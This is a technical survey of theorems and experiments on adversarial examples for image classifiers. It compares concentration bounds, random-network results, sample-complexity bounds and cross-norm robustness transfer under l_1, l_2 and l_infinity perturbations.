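The total of a random input has a standard deviation of 16. An l_2 adversary with radius 0.5 can move it by 28, and an l_infinity adversary with radius 8/255 can move it by 96. The two classifiers are therefore about equally vulnerable in l_2, but in l_infinity the one that uses the total is highly vulnerable and the other is almost safe. The geometry of the cube makes both vulnerable in l_2. Vulnerability in l_infinity depends on how a classifier uses its inputs, so a theorem that ignores this can't establish much about it.

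The bound is somewhat stronger for small classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the images of that class were spread evenly over that region, step 4 would imply that at least 23% of them are vulnerable at 8/255.

The conversion from l_2 fails for l_0, so Shafahi and colleagues use a different inequality, Talagrand's. It shows that changing k of an image's d values is enough to cause misclassification for all but a share 2U exp(−k²/d) of the class. With U = 1 and d = 3,072, changing 150 values is enough for 99.9% of the images.

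### How spread out real images are

All of these bounds depend on the density limit, which is U on the cube and V on the sphere. Uniform noise has U = 1, but photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their U must be very large.

Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the effect with MNIST digits enlarged by copying each pixel into a b by b block. They prove that the fundamental l_2 limit grows by a factor of b, even though the formula seems to make larger images more vulnerable relative to their size. If every classifier of small digits is vulnerable at radius ε with some probability, every classifier of enlarged digits is vulnerable at radius bε with at least that probability, and the reverse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by copying pixels or averaging blocks. They note that the proof works for any norm. In l_infinity neither operation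 lengthens a perturbation, so the limit doesn't change with resolution.

Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern in l_2, tolerating perturbations about twice as large on 112 by 112 digits as on 56 by 56 digits. CIFAR-10 images have nearly as many values as 56 by 56 digits (3,072 against 3,136) but were far easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10 classes being more varied and therefore less dense.

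Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how small the occupied region is. They took photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the generator that made them, and scaled each set to several resolutions. For each class they drew a box around the images, aligned with the class's principal components, and wrote its volume as exp(−λd). The averages over classes were:

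| Dataset | λ at 32 by 32 | λ at 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

If a class lies inside its box, U is at least exp(λd), so the cube theorem is useful only when πε² is larger than about λd. For the seeds at 32 by 32, this requires an l_2 perturbation to change each value by about 0.5 on average, which is half the full range. Attacks on trained networks typically needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01. In l_infinity, the same condition requires ε to be at least 28, but no value can change by more than 1.

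The box requires more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing a few hundred or more originals. Altered copies probably vary in fewer directions than new photographs would, which would make the boxes too small. But the margin is so wide that this hardly matters. At an average change of 0.01, any λ above about 0.001 makes the theorem vacuous.

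Pal and colleagues proved that robust classification requires at least one class to be concentrated in a region of exponentially small volume. But a small region isn't enough to make a class safe, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and the boxes don't measure that distance.

Another way to test the theorems is to estimate concentration directly. One chooses a share of the images, say 5%, and searches for a region that contains this share and grows as little as possible when enlarged by ε. If the best region grows to contain only 6% of the images, an error rate of 5% is compatible with an adversarial error rate of 6%, and no argument from concentration alone can prove a higher one. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under l_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) does this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both l_2 and l_infinity, searching only among half-spaces.

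The norm determines which half-space is best. Enlarging a half-space with weights w by ε moves its boundary by ε‖w‖_{p*} in the score w·x, so the growth is small if the score varies a lot between images compared with ‖w‖_{p*}. If the images had a Gaussian distribution, the best w in l_2 would point in the direction of greatest variance. In l_infinity, the best w maximises the standard deviation of w·x subject to ‖w‖_1 = 1. The standard deviation is a convex function of w, so a w with one nonzero entry maximises it, and the best half-space depends only on the colour value that varies most.

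So the one-pixel classifier is also the extremal case here. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and 8/255 is an eighth of that. Under the Gaussian assumption, expanding a one-pixel region that contains 5% of the images by 8/255 increases its share to only 6.4%.

The half-space paper concludes that concentration of the data can't explain why the best classifiers of its time were so vulnerable. That conclusion is sound for the isoperimetric theorems. However, the search ignores the labels, so nobody knows whether a trainable classifier's errors could be confined to the kind of region it finds.

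### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems holds for any fixed non-zero input x and assumes instead that the network is random, with independent Gaussian weights. The sign of the network's single output f(x) is the label. With high probability, some perturbation of l_2 length around ‖x‖_2/√d flips the label. Since ‖x‖_2/√d is the root mean square of the entries of x, the l_2 length of the whole perturbation is only about the size of one typical entry.

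Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before, up to a factor that grows slowly with d. They point out that their result covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists, which is presumably true of any task where people are not fooled. The isoperimetric theorems can't cover such tasks, because they apply to every classifier.

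*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step along the gradient finds adversarial examples in two-layer networks whose width is less than exponential in d and, for ReLU units, somewhat larger than d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest layer isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function.

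The depth has to stay fixed. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which therefore has no adversarial examples.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Write g for the gradient of f at x. For any step δ,

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − g·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_2 × (the largest l_2 change in the gradient within distance ‖δ‖_2 of x).

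Suppose the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length within distance 1.2|f(x)|/‖g‖_2 of x. A step of that length along g, against the sign of f(x), then moves the output by at least 1.08|f(x)|, which flips the label. The proof therefore needs |f(x)|/‖g‖_2 to be small and the gradient to be nearly constant over a ball of about that radius.

The first part is easy to see for ReLU networks without bias terms. Such a network satisfies f(x) = g·x, where g is the gradient at x, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the direction of g is uniformly random for a fixed x. The ratio |f(x)|/‖g‖_2 is the length of x's projection onto that direction. In high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to x, so this length is about ‖x‖_2/√d times the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, and it is below 2‖x‖_2/√d in 95% of cases. A random linear classifier needs a perturbation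 of the same order, so the general theorem can't be improved much.

For the second part, the example is a two-layer network with an input x of length √d. Each hidden unit receives w·x, a standard Gaussian number. A step of length 1 changes w·x by about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072. If the activation function is smooth, its slope changes by a similarly small amount. A ReLU's slope changes only if the unit switches on or off, and a fixed step of length 1 switches about 0.6% of the units. These changes have random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by about 11% of its length.

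An adversary chooses the step after seeing the weights, so this estimate has to hold for all steps at once. Bubeck and colleagues prove this by checking a fine grid of possible steps and showing that the estimated quantity changes little between grid points. In their simulations with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped all 10,000 samples once d and the width were both above 50. The step needed was about the same length at every size, and this also held for networks with up to six hidden layers.

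### A sign step in l_infinity

All five random-network papers, including the one on convolutional networks described below, state their theorems in l_2. The following l_infinity version is derived from those theorems and does not appear in any of the five papers.

An l_2 step of length ε_2 along the gradient changes the output by ε_2‖g‖_2 to first order. A sign step moves every entry by the same amount ε_∞, up or down according to the sign of the gradient's entry, and changes the output by ε_∞‖g‖_1. The two changes are equal when

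ε_∞ = ε_2 ‖g‖_2/‖g‖_1.

For a uniformly random direction, ‖g‖_1 is about 0.8√d times ‖g‖_2, as for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights. Hence

ε_∞ ≈ 1.25 ε_2/√d.

This first-order calculation still requires the gradient to be nearly constant along the sign step. That step has l_2 length √d ε_∞, which is only 1.25ε_2, so the l_2 proof also covers it if the proof's bound on the gradient's change holds in every direction and at a radius 25% larger. Bartlett and colleagues bound this change over a ball whose radius grows almost as fast as the square root of the narrowest layer's width. The step's length stays constant, so it fits well within the ball when the network is wide enough.

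The sign step is the original "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues. Montanari and Wu note that this attack was designed for l_infinity and that theorists replaced it with a plain gradient step when they moved to l_2.

One could also keep the l_2 step and measure its largest entry. The largest of d Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln d), so the plain gradient step has an l_infinity length of about ε_2√(2 ln d/d). For ε_2 = 0.5 the three conversions give:

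| L_infinity perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Direction rule, ε_2 | 127.5/255 | 127.5/255 |
| Plain gradient step, ε_2√(2 ln d/d) | 9.2/255 | 1.6/255 |
| Sign step, 1.25ε_2/√d | 2.9/255 | 0.4/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the sign step is more than three times smaller than the plain step and 44 times smaller than the direction rule's figure. If no l_2 perturbation shorter than ε_2 flips the label, then no l_infinity perturbation smaller than ε_2/√d can flip it. The sign step is only 25% above this lower bound, so it is close to the smallest possible.

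The derivation fails if the gradient is concentrated on a few entries. With a single non-zero entry, ‖g‖_1 equals ‖g‖_2 and the sign step needs ε_∞ = ε_2, the direction rule's figure. Its l_2 length is then √d ε_2, far outside the ball where the l_2 proof controls the gradient. (Leaving the other entries alone avoids that problem, but the l_infinity length is still ε_2.)

The available proofs differ in whether they support the step:

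| Theorem | What the proof controls | Does the sign step follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | the gradient stays long throughout a ball, but may turn | not from this proof |
| Bubeck and colleagues | the gradient is nearly constant in every direction | yes |
| Bartlett and colleagues | the gradient is nearly constant in every direction | yes |
| Montanari and Wu | the function is nearly linear along the gradient | no, only the plain step |

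A sign step makes an angle of about 37 degrees with a random gradient, so showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient doesn't cover it. Montanari and Wu do show that the gradient of a two-layer network has nearly independent Gaussian entries, which is enough to establish the l_infinity norm of ε_2√(2 ln d/d) for a plain gradient step, at any network width.

### Convolutional networks

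*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that when no input value is larger than 1, one gradient step of constant length flips the label of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. If most values are also far from zero, the step is again of order ‖x‖_2/√d. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

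The earlier proofs fail in two places for a convolution because it shares its weights across positions. A fully connected Gaussian layer has the same distribution however its input is rotated, so the gradient's direction is uniformly distributed. Rotating a whole image mixes its positions and destroys the structure of a convolution, so the gradient's direction need not be uniform, and the factor of 1.25 doesn't carry over.

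Shared weights also mean far fewer independent random numbers, so the usual bounds on the singular values of a random matrix are too weak. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into waves of different frequencies, which a convolution doesn't mix. The piece for each frequency has at most twice as many dimensions as the layer has input channels, which is small enough for the usual bounds to work, and there are few enough frequencies for all the bounds to hold at once.

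The proof shows that as the image grows, the gradient's largest entry tends to zero while its l_2 length stays above a constant. The l_infinity length of the plain gradient step therefore also tends to zero.

Their lemmas also seem to give a sign step of order 1/√d, where d is the total number of input values. This is again a derivation, not a result they state. The last layer is fully connected, with Gaussian weights independent of the convolutions. Once the convolutions are fixed, every entry of the gradient g is Gaussian, and its typical size depends on how strongly that input value affects the last convolutional layer. One of their lemmas bounds this effect from below, which makes the typical entry at least a constant divided by √d. So ‖g‖_1 is at least of order √d, and a sign step with ε_∞ of order 1/√d can flip the label. The l_2 length of this step is a constant, but it may be larger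 than that of the plain step, in which case their control of the gradient would have to hold over a correspondingly larger ball. The constants depend on the depth and the activation function and could be far worse than 1.25.

### From random to trained networks

The proofs depend on nearly linear behaviour, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves it. The l_infinity version also requires the gradient to remain spread out after training.

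Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with the images scaled so that ‖x‖_2/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within an l_2 distance of a few units. This is some evidence that the predicted distances have the right order of magnitude.

Changing the image resolution is a more demanding test. If the random-network theorems described trained networks, the l_2 length of the perturbation would stay the same as the image grew, because ‖x‖_2/√d hardly changes. If trained networks followed the limit for enlarged digits, the length would grow in proportion to the image's side. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the vegetable seeds at several resolutions and measured the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified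 correctly. Converted to l_2 lengths, their figures are 1.7 at 64 by 64 and 4.6 at 400 by 400, compared with the 10.8 that growth in proportion to the side would have given at the larger size.

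## Sample complexity when the perturbation norm changes

Adversarial training can make a network robust on its training images but leave it vulnerable on new ones. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set but 47% on the test set. Later methods narrowed the gap, with roughly 80% on the training set and 60% on the test set. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to keep this gap small, and it can depend on the norm used to limit the adversary's perturbations.

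### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Take m training inputs and choose a label σ_i of +1 or −1 for each by tossing a coin. The average of σ_i f(x_i) is large if the outputs of f agree with these labels. The complexity of a class F is the highest such average that any function in F reaches, averaged over the coin tosses:

R(F) = E max_{f in F} (σ_1 f(x_1) + … + σ_m f(x_m))/m.

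The complexity is 0 for a class with only one function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the m inputs. In the second case, a low training error is no evidence of a low test error.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, give the standard bound for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 99%, every function in the class satisfies

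test loss ≤ training loss + 2R + 3√(ln 200/(2m)),

where R is the complexity of the losses. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the last term is 0.022.

The same bound holds under attack if we replace each loss with its maximum over the perturbation ball. The Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity. For a binary classifier, we can use a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to ρ. The robust test error is then at most the share of training inputs whose worst-case margin is below ρ, plus 2/ρ times the complexity of the worst-case margins, plus the bound's last term.

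### The dimension factor for linear classifiers

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, work out this complexity for linear classifiers w·x whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_s ≤ W. An l_p attack of size ε lowers the margin from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_{p*}, so the complexity is the average over the coin tosses of

max_w (w·u − εv‖w‖_{p*}),

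where u is the average of σ_i y_i x_i and v is the average of the σ_i. The first term alone gives the ordinary complexity. The second can raise the maximum only when v is negative, and it does so most when ‖w‖_{p*} is as large as the limit on ‖w‖_s allows. The average size of v is at most 1/√m, and by symmetry the negative values account for half of that. The attack therefore adds at most

εW/(2√m) × max(1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/s)).

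The last factor is the largest possible ratio ‖w‖_{p*}/‖w‖_s, which is the conversion factor from l_s to l_{p*}. Since 1/p* = 1 − 1/p, this factor max(1, d^(1/p* − 1/s)) equals max(1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/s)).

| Perturbations | Weights bounded in l_1 | Weights bounded in l_2 |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 1 | 1 |
| l_infinity | 1 | √d (55 on CIFAR-10, 388 on ImageNet) |

For l_1 perturbations, the factor is 1 whichever norm constrains the weights. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as both the ordinary complexity and 1/√2 times the term above, so a tighter analysis cannot remove the factor of √d. Since the term shrinks like 1/√m, offsetting √d takes d times as many examples.

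They recommend limiting the weights in l_s with s ≤ p*, which means l_1 for an l_infinity adversary. This removes the factor, but the same W is a much stricter limit in l_1. A weight vector of l_2 length 1 whose entries all have equal magnitude has l_1 length √d, so a class that includes it needs W = √d, which makes the attack term as large as before. The l_1 limit therefore reduces the data needed only if some good classifier concentrates its weights on a few input coordinates. It also adds a factor of √(2 ln(2d)) to the bound on ordinary complexity, but this factor grows very slowly, from 4.2 on CIFAR-10 to 5.0 on ImageNet.

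An l_infinity bound at radius ε also follows from applying the l_2 theorem at radius √d ε, because the l_2 ball of that radius contains the l_infinity ball of radius ε. The resulting complexity term is exactly the same as in the direct l_infinity theorem when the weights are l_2-bounded, but √d times larger when they are l_1-bounded. Even with l_2-bounded weights, the direct theorem is better overall because it requires low training error only under l_infinity attacks, not throughout the larger l_2 ball.

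The factor of √d also matters less when compared with the ordinary complexity of image classifiers. With l_2-bounded weights, that complexity is at most W/√m times the typical l_2 norm of an image, which is about 30 on CIFAR-10. An l_infinity attack of 8/255 adds at most 0.87 W/√m, only a few per cent of the total. The ordinary term already includes a factor of √d because the l_2 norm of an image typically grows with √d. The attack has a larger effect on the training error, because it can lower every margin by up to √d εW, or 1.74W.

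### Deep networks

A deep network has no simple formula for its worst perturbation, and two networks usually have different worst perturbations for the same image. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two networks, A and B, at a single point, the worst perturbation for A, where A is the network with the lower worst-case margin. B's margin there can't be lower than B's worst-case margin, so the gap between the networks' margins at this point is at least as large as the gap between their worst-case margins. This step works for any closed and bounded perturbation set, and the rest of the proof counts how many networks it takes to approximate all the others.

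For a limit on each layer's Frobenius norm, the resulting bound is proportional to

max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (B_p + ε),

where B_p is the largest l_p length of any training image. For l_infinity the first factor is √d, but an image with values between 0 and 1 has an l_infinity length of at most 1. If the CIFAR-10 training set includes an all-white image, the product is 55.9 for l_2 attacks of size 0.5 and 57.2 for l_infinity attacks of size 8/255. Nearly all of the apparent dimension penalty comes from measuring the same image in a different norm. If the l_1 norm of each row of weights is limited instead, the factor disappears for every p.

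The bound is much too loose to predict the actual gap. For a network with two hidden layers of 3,072 units, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the complexity term exceeds 1,000 for any weights that let a training image reach the margin ρ, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A corresponding lower bound lacks the upper bound's dependence on width and depth, so much of the looseness may come from the proof. In experiments, the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and it rose with the robust generalisation gap. This is evidence that the weight norms matter, but it doesn't support the size of the bound.

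### Images with few hidden variables

The factor of √d shrinks if the data have a suitable low-dimensional structure. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) study inputs x = Wz, where W is a d by k matrix and z contains k Gaussian variables with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. They also allow an increasing function applied to each entry of Wz. They ask how much error an attack adds to the classifier that is most accurate without one, so their work concerns the best achievable classifier rather than the number of samples.

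For two equally common classes, that classifier recovers z·μ from the image and checks its sign. This score has standard deviation ‖μ‖_2 within each class. An l_2 perturbation of size ε can move it by at most ε‖μ‖_2/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W. The perturbation therefore adds at most about 0.4ε/σ_min to the error, which approaches zero if σ_min grows while ε stays fixed.

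For p ≥ 2, the theorem requires

ε_p d^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ_min → 0.

This condition is the l_2 condition with the radius set to that of the smallest l_2 ball containing the l_p ball. The l_p result therefore follows from the l_2 result, because every perturbation in the l_p ball is also in that l_2 ball.

The converted condition is far harder to meet in l_infinity than in l_2. If each pixel has variance 1 within a class, the squares of W's k singular values sum to d, so σ_min is at most √(d/k). In l_2, a fixed ε becomes negligible as d/k grows. In l_infinity, the quantity that has to vanish is at least ε√k, so it cannot vanish while ε is fixed, however large the image is.

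Low-dimensional structure still helps, because √k can replace √d in the bound on how far the score moves. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate of about 35 intrinsic dimensions for CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 is an eighth of a typical pixel's standard deviation, so in the most favourable case with k = 35 the bound is 0.74 standard deviations, compared with about 7 for k = 3,072. Real images don't lie in a 35-dimensional flat subspace, so these figures only indicate the scale.

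One theorem in the paper covers training and testing under different norms. If the condition above holds, a linear classifier trained adversarially in l_2 on such data has vanishing extra error under l_p attacks. Adversarial training in l_2 penalises the length of the weight vector, and any component perpendicular to the columns of W would add length without changing the training scores. The trained weights therefore stay within the data's subspace, where the scores vary most relative to the length of the weights. The theorem limits only the extra error from the attack, so a classifier trained on too few examples may still have a high ordinary error.

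### Regression and the norm an optimiser prefers

In linear regression, the error under attack depends on the ordinary error and one norm of the weights. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the average squared error under l_p attacks of size ε is the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_{p*})².

If R is the ordinary squared error, the average adversarial squared error lies between R + ε²‖w‖_{p*}² and (√R + ε‖w‖_{p*})², which differ by at most a factor of 2. Knowing only ‖w‖_2 is enough to bound the l_infinity error, because ‖w‖_2 ≤ ‖w‖_1 ≤ √d ‖w‖_2.

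They apply this to the fit with the smallest l_2 norm among all weights that fit the training data exactly. With 100 examples, independent features of variance 1, true weights of l_2 length 1, noise of variance 1 and ε = 2, their formulas give these ranges for the squared error:

| Features | l_2 attack | l_infinity attack, from ‖w‖_2 alone | l_infinity attack, with ‖w‖_1 ≈ 0.8√d ‖w‖_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
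| 200 | 8.5 to 16 | 8.5 to 1,312 | 766 to 854 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 2.9 to 929 | 540 to 606 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 886 | 514 to 578 |

The bounds from ‖w‖_2 alone are too wide to be informative, but in simulations the l_infinity error stayed close to the upper bound. Ribeiro and Schön estimated the coefficient of 0.8 in the last column from simulations and state it as a conjecture. One would also expect this value when features far outnumber examples, because the fitted weights then point in an almost random direction. As features are added, the l_2 error falls nearly to the ordinary error of about 2, while the l_infinity error levels off above 500. If the features are rescaled to keep the input's l_2 length constant, the l_infinity error grows without limit.

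An optimiser can reach the exact fit with the smallest norm even when the objective doesn't penalise the norm, which is an example of implicit bias. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Any other exact fit differs from this solution by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and adding that vector increases the l_2 norm of the weights. Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest l_2 norm.

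One training example shows why the adversary's norm matters. Let the input be (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the target 8. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights w = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), with l_2 norm 2.83 and l_1 norm 6. The weights (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) also fit the example, and both their norms are 4. An l_2 perturbation of size 0.1 can move the prediction by up to 0.28 with the first weights and 0.4 with the second. For an l_infinity perturbation of the same size, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. The fit that gradient descent finds is therefore more robust in l_2 but less robust in l_infinity.

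Adversarial training can replace the implicit preference with an explicit one. Ribeiro and Schön point out that training against l_infinity attacks resembles lasso regression, which penalises ‖w‖_1, while training against l_2 attacks resembles ridge regression, which penalises ‖w‖_2.

More data can make the smallest-norm fit less robust. With 1,000 features, the l_2 error under attack rises from 2.9–5.5 with 100 examples to 8.5–16 with 500. The larger sample forces the fit to reproduce more of the true weights and more of the noise, and both lengthen w. This doesn't contradict the complexity bounds, because they assume a fixed limit on the weights and exact fitting without a penalty doesn't impose one.

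### An adversary who alters the training data

In their work on principal components, Awasthi and colleagues replace the inclusion factor with a quantity that depends on the data. Their adversary moves every training example by up to ε in l_p, with p > 2, before the learner receives it. The learner's task is to find the r directions in which the original Gaussian data vary most.

The role of the dimension d is easier to see in a simpler problem, estimating the mean. An l_infinity adversary can add ε to every entry of every example. This moves the mean by √d ε in l_2, and the learner can't detect the shift from any number of examples. But if the learner knows that only k entries of the true mean can be non-zero, it can ignore the rest, and the unavoidable error falls to √k ε.

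For principal components, the corresponding quantity is κ, the p→2 operator norm of the projection Π onto the r main directions. Only the part of a perturbation along those directions contributes to κ, and its l_2 length is at most κε. For l_infinity, converting the whole perturbation to l_2 first would give a bound of √d ε, regardless of the data. If r = 1 and the main direction spreads evenly over 49 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, κ is 7, while √d is about 55.

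If the r main directions have clearly larger variance than the others, and the variances are of constant size, the squared error in the estimated projection is of order √r κε plus a sampling error. Only the sampling error shrinks with more data. Within a range of ε, a lower bound matches the first term up to logarithmic factors for every set of main directions, not just the worst set. This makes κ the right replacement for √d in this problem.

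The norm also affects how many examples the learner needs. In l_infinity, the efficient algorithm uses a number of examples proportional to κ⁴ log d, while a much slower one needs only κ² log d. For a flat main direction, κ² equals d, so the two requirements grow like d² and d, ignoring the logarithm. No efficient algorithm can close this gap if the planted clique problem, a standard problem about finding hidden groups in random graphs, is as hard as most researchers believe.

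### Training on one threat model and facing a larger one

So far the classifiers have mostly faced the attack for which their bounds were designed. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, published a bound in 2022 for a learner who trains against a source threat model S and then faces a larger target T that contains S. They split the difference between target test loss and source training loss into two parts:

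(target test loss − source test loss) + (source test loss − source training loss).

Rademacher complexity can bound the second part. For the first, they write the classifier as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier g. The variation of h over a threat model is the largest l_2 distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. If the loss changes by at most a per unit of change in g's output, and g by at most b per unit of change in the features, then

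target test loss − source test loss ≤ ab × (variation of h over T).

The proof uses the fact that the unperturbed input belongs to both S and T, so the source loss is at least the loss at that input. Moving from that input to the worst point in T changes the features by at most the variation, and the loss by at most ab times the variation. The proof uses no other property of S, so the bound is the same whether the learner trained against a large source ball or no attack. Source training can help only by reducing the variation over T.

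The learner can't measure the variation over T without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function, an increasing function of the variation over S that bounds the variation over T and tends to zero as the variation over S does. If S contains only the unperturbed input, the variation over S is always zero, so in general no such function exists.

For a linear feature extractor h(x) = Ax, the expansion function can be computed from operator norms. The variation over an l_p ball of radius ε is exactly 2ε‖A‖_{p→2}. The usual l_2 and l_infinity balls on CIFAR-10 don't contain each other, so T has to be their union, and its variation is the larger of the two balls' variations. If the source is the l_2 ball of radius 0.5, adding the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 can increase the variation by a factor of at most 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5. If the source is the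 l_infinity ball, adding the l_2 ball can increase it by a factor of up to 0.5/(8/255), or about 16, which is reached when h depends on a single colour value.

A nonlinear extractor has no such limit unless something restricts its shape. It could be constant on the source ball around every image and change sharply just outside it. Dai and colleagues propose variation regularisation, which adds the variation over S to the training loss. Whether this also reduces the variation over T depends on how the trained network behaves in the part of the target ball that lies outside the source ball.

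## What trained networks show about transfer between norms

Only experiments can show how a trained network behaves outside its training ball. In the usual experiment, researchers train a network against attacks in one norm, attack it in the others and count the test images it still classifies correctly. They report the accuracy for each norm and often the union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm. Union accuracy can't be higher than the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it is lower if some images survive the attacks in that norm but not those in another.

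Croce and Hein ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2022 with PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They used the usual radii of 8/255 in l_infinity, 0.5 in l_2 and 12 in l_1, and averaged over three training runs:

| Trained against | No attack | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l_2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
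| l_1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

All three networks hold up well in l_2. Much less robustness transfers between l_1 and l_infinity, and almost none from l_infinity to l_1.

Each successful attack on an image proves a vulnerability that transfers between norms by the direction rule. The l_1 attacks reduced the l_infinity-trained network's accuracy to 6.3%, so with pixel limits, its robust l_2 accuracy at radius √12 (about 3.46) is at most 6.3%.

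### The radii can decide the result

Whether robustness transfers between two norms depends on the radius chosen for each. At an l_1 radius of 8/255, the l_infinity-trained network would be at least as robust in l_1 as it is in l_infinity, because the l_1 ball lies inside the l_infinity ball of the same radius.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Six attacks were in l_infinity, six in l_2 and seven in l_1. Another six changed the coefficients that JPEG compression computes, and seven warped the image slightly. Within each type, the radius doubled from one attack to the next. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the radius ranged from 1/255 to 32/255 in l_infinity, from 0.59 to 18.8 in l_2 and from 37.5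 to 2,400 in l_1.

Kang and colleagues chose these ranges by two rules. Training against the smallest radius should give about the same accuracy on unattacked images as ordinary training. The largest radius should either reduce accuracy substantially, even after adversarial training, or change the images enough to confuse people. To show the effect of choosing ranges differently, they deliberately selected an unbalanced subset of their results, in which the l_1 and warping attacks look stronger than they do over the full ranges.

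Their clearest case of failed transfer was outside the l_p norms. Training against strong warping improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under every other type of attack.

They also found that l_2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than l_infinity training under l_infinity attacks, and higher accuracy under everything else. They took this as some evidence that l_2 is the better norm to train against. But the l_2 radii in that comparison ran from 300/255 to 4,800/255 and the l_infinity radii from 1/255 to 16/255, so each l_2 radius was 300 times its l_infinity counterpart. The l_2 ball contains the l_infinity ball once its radius is 388 times as large. The l_2 radii were 77% of that, so it isn't surprising that l_2 training lost little accuracy under l_infinity attacks.

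On CIFAR-10, the usual l_2 radius of 0.5 is only 29% of the 1.74 needed to contain the l_infinity ball. Training in l_2 gives 27.3% robust accuracy in l_infinity, compared with 48.1% for l_infinity training. The l_2-trained network still has the better union accuracy because it does less badly in l_1.

### A distribution on which two norms exclude each other

In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data no classifier can resist both l_1 and l_infinity attacks. They used a distribution with one strong feature and many weak ones, which Tsipras and colleagues had introduced to show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness:

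- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The strong feature x_0 equals y with probability p_0, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x_1, …, x_d are independent Gaussian numbers with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 3,072 and α = 3, η is only 0.054, yet the sum of the weak features has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

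The l_infinity adversary has radius 2η. It can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves each mean from ηy to −ηy, so these features now favor the wrong label. The l_1 adversary has radius 2, enough to replace x_0 with −x_0. By the theorem, the average of any classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2, so no classifier does better on this average than one that always answers +1.

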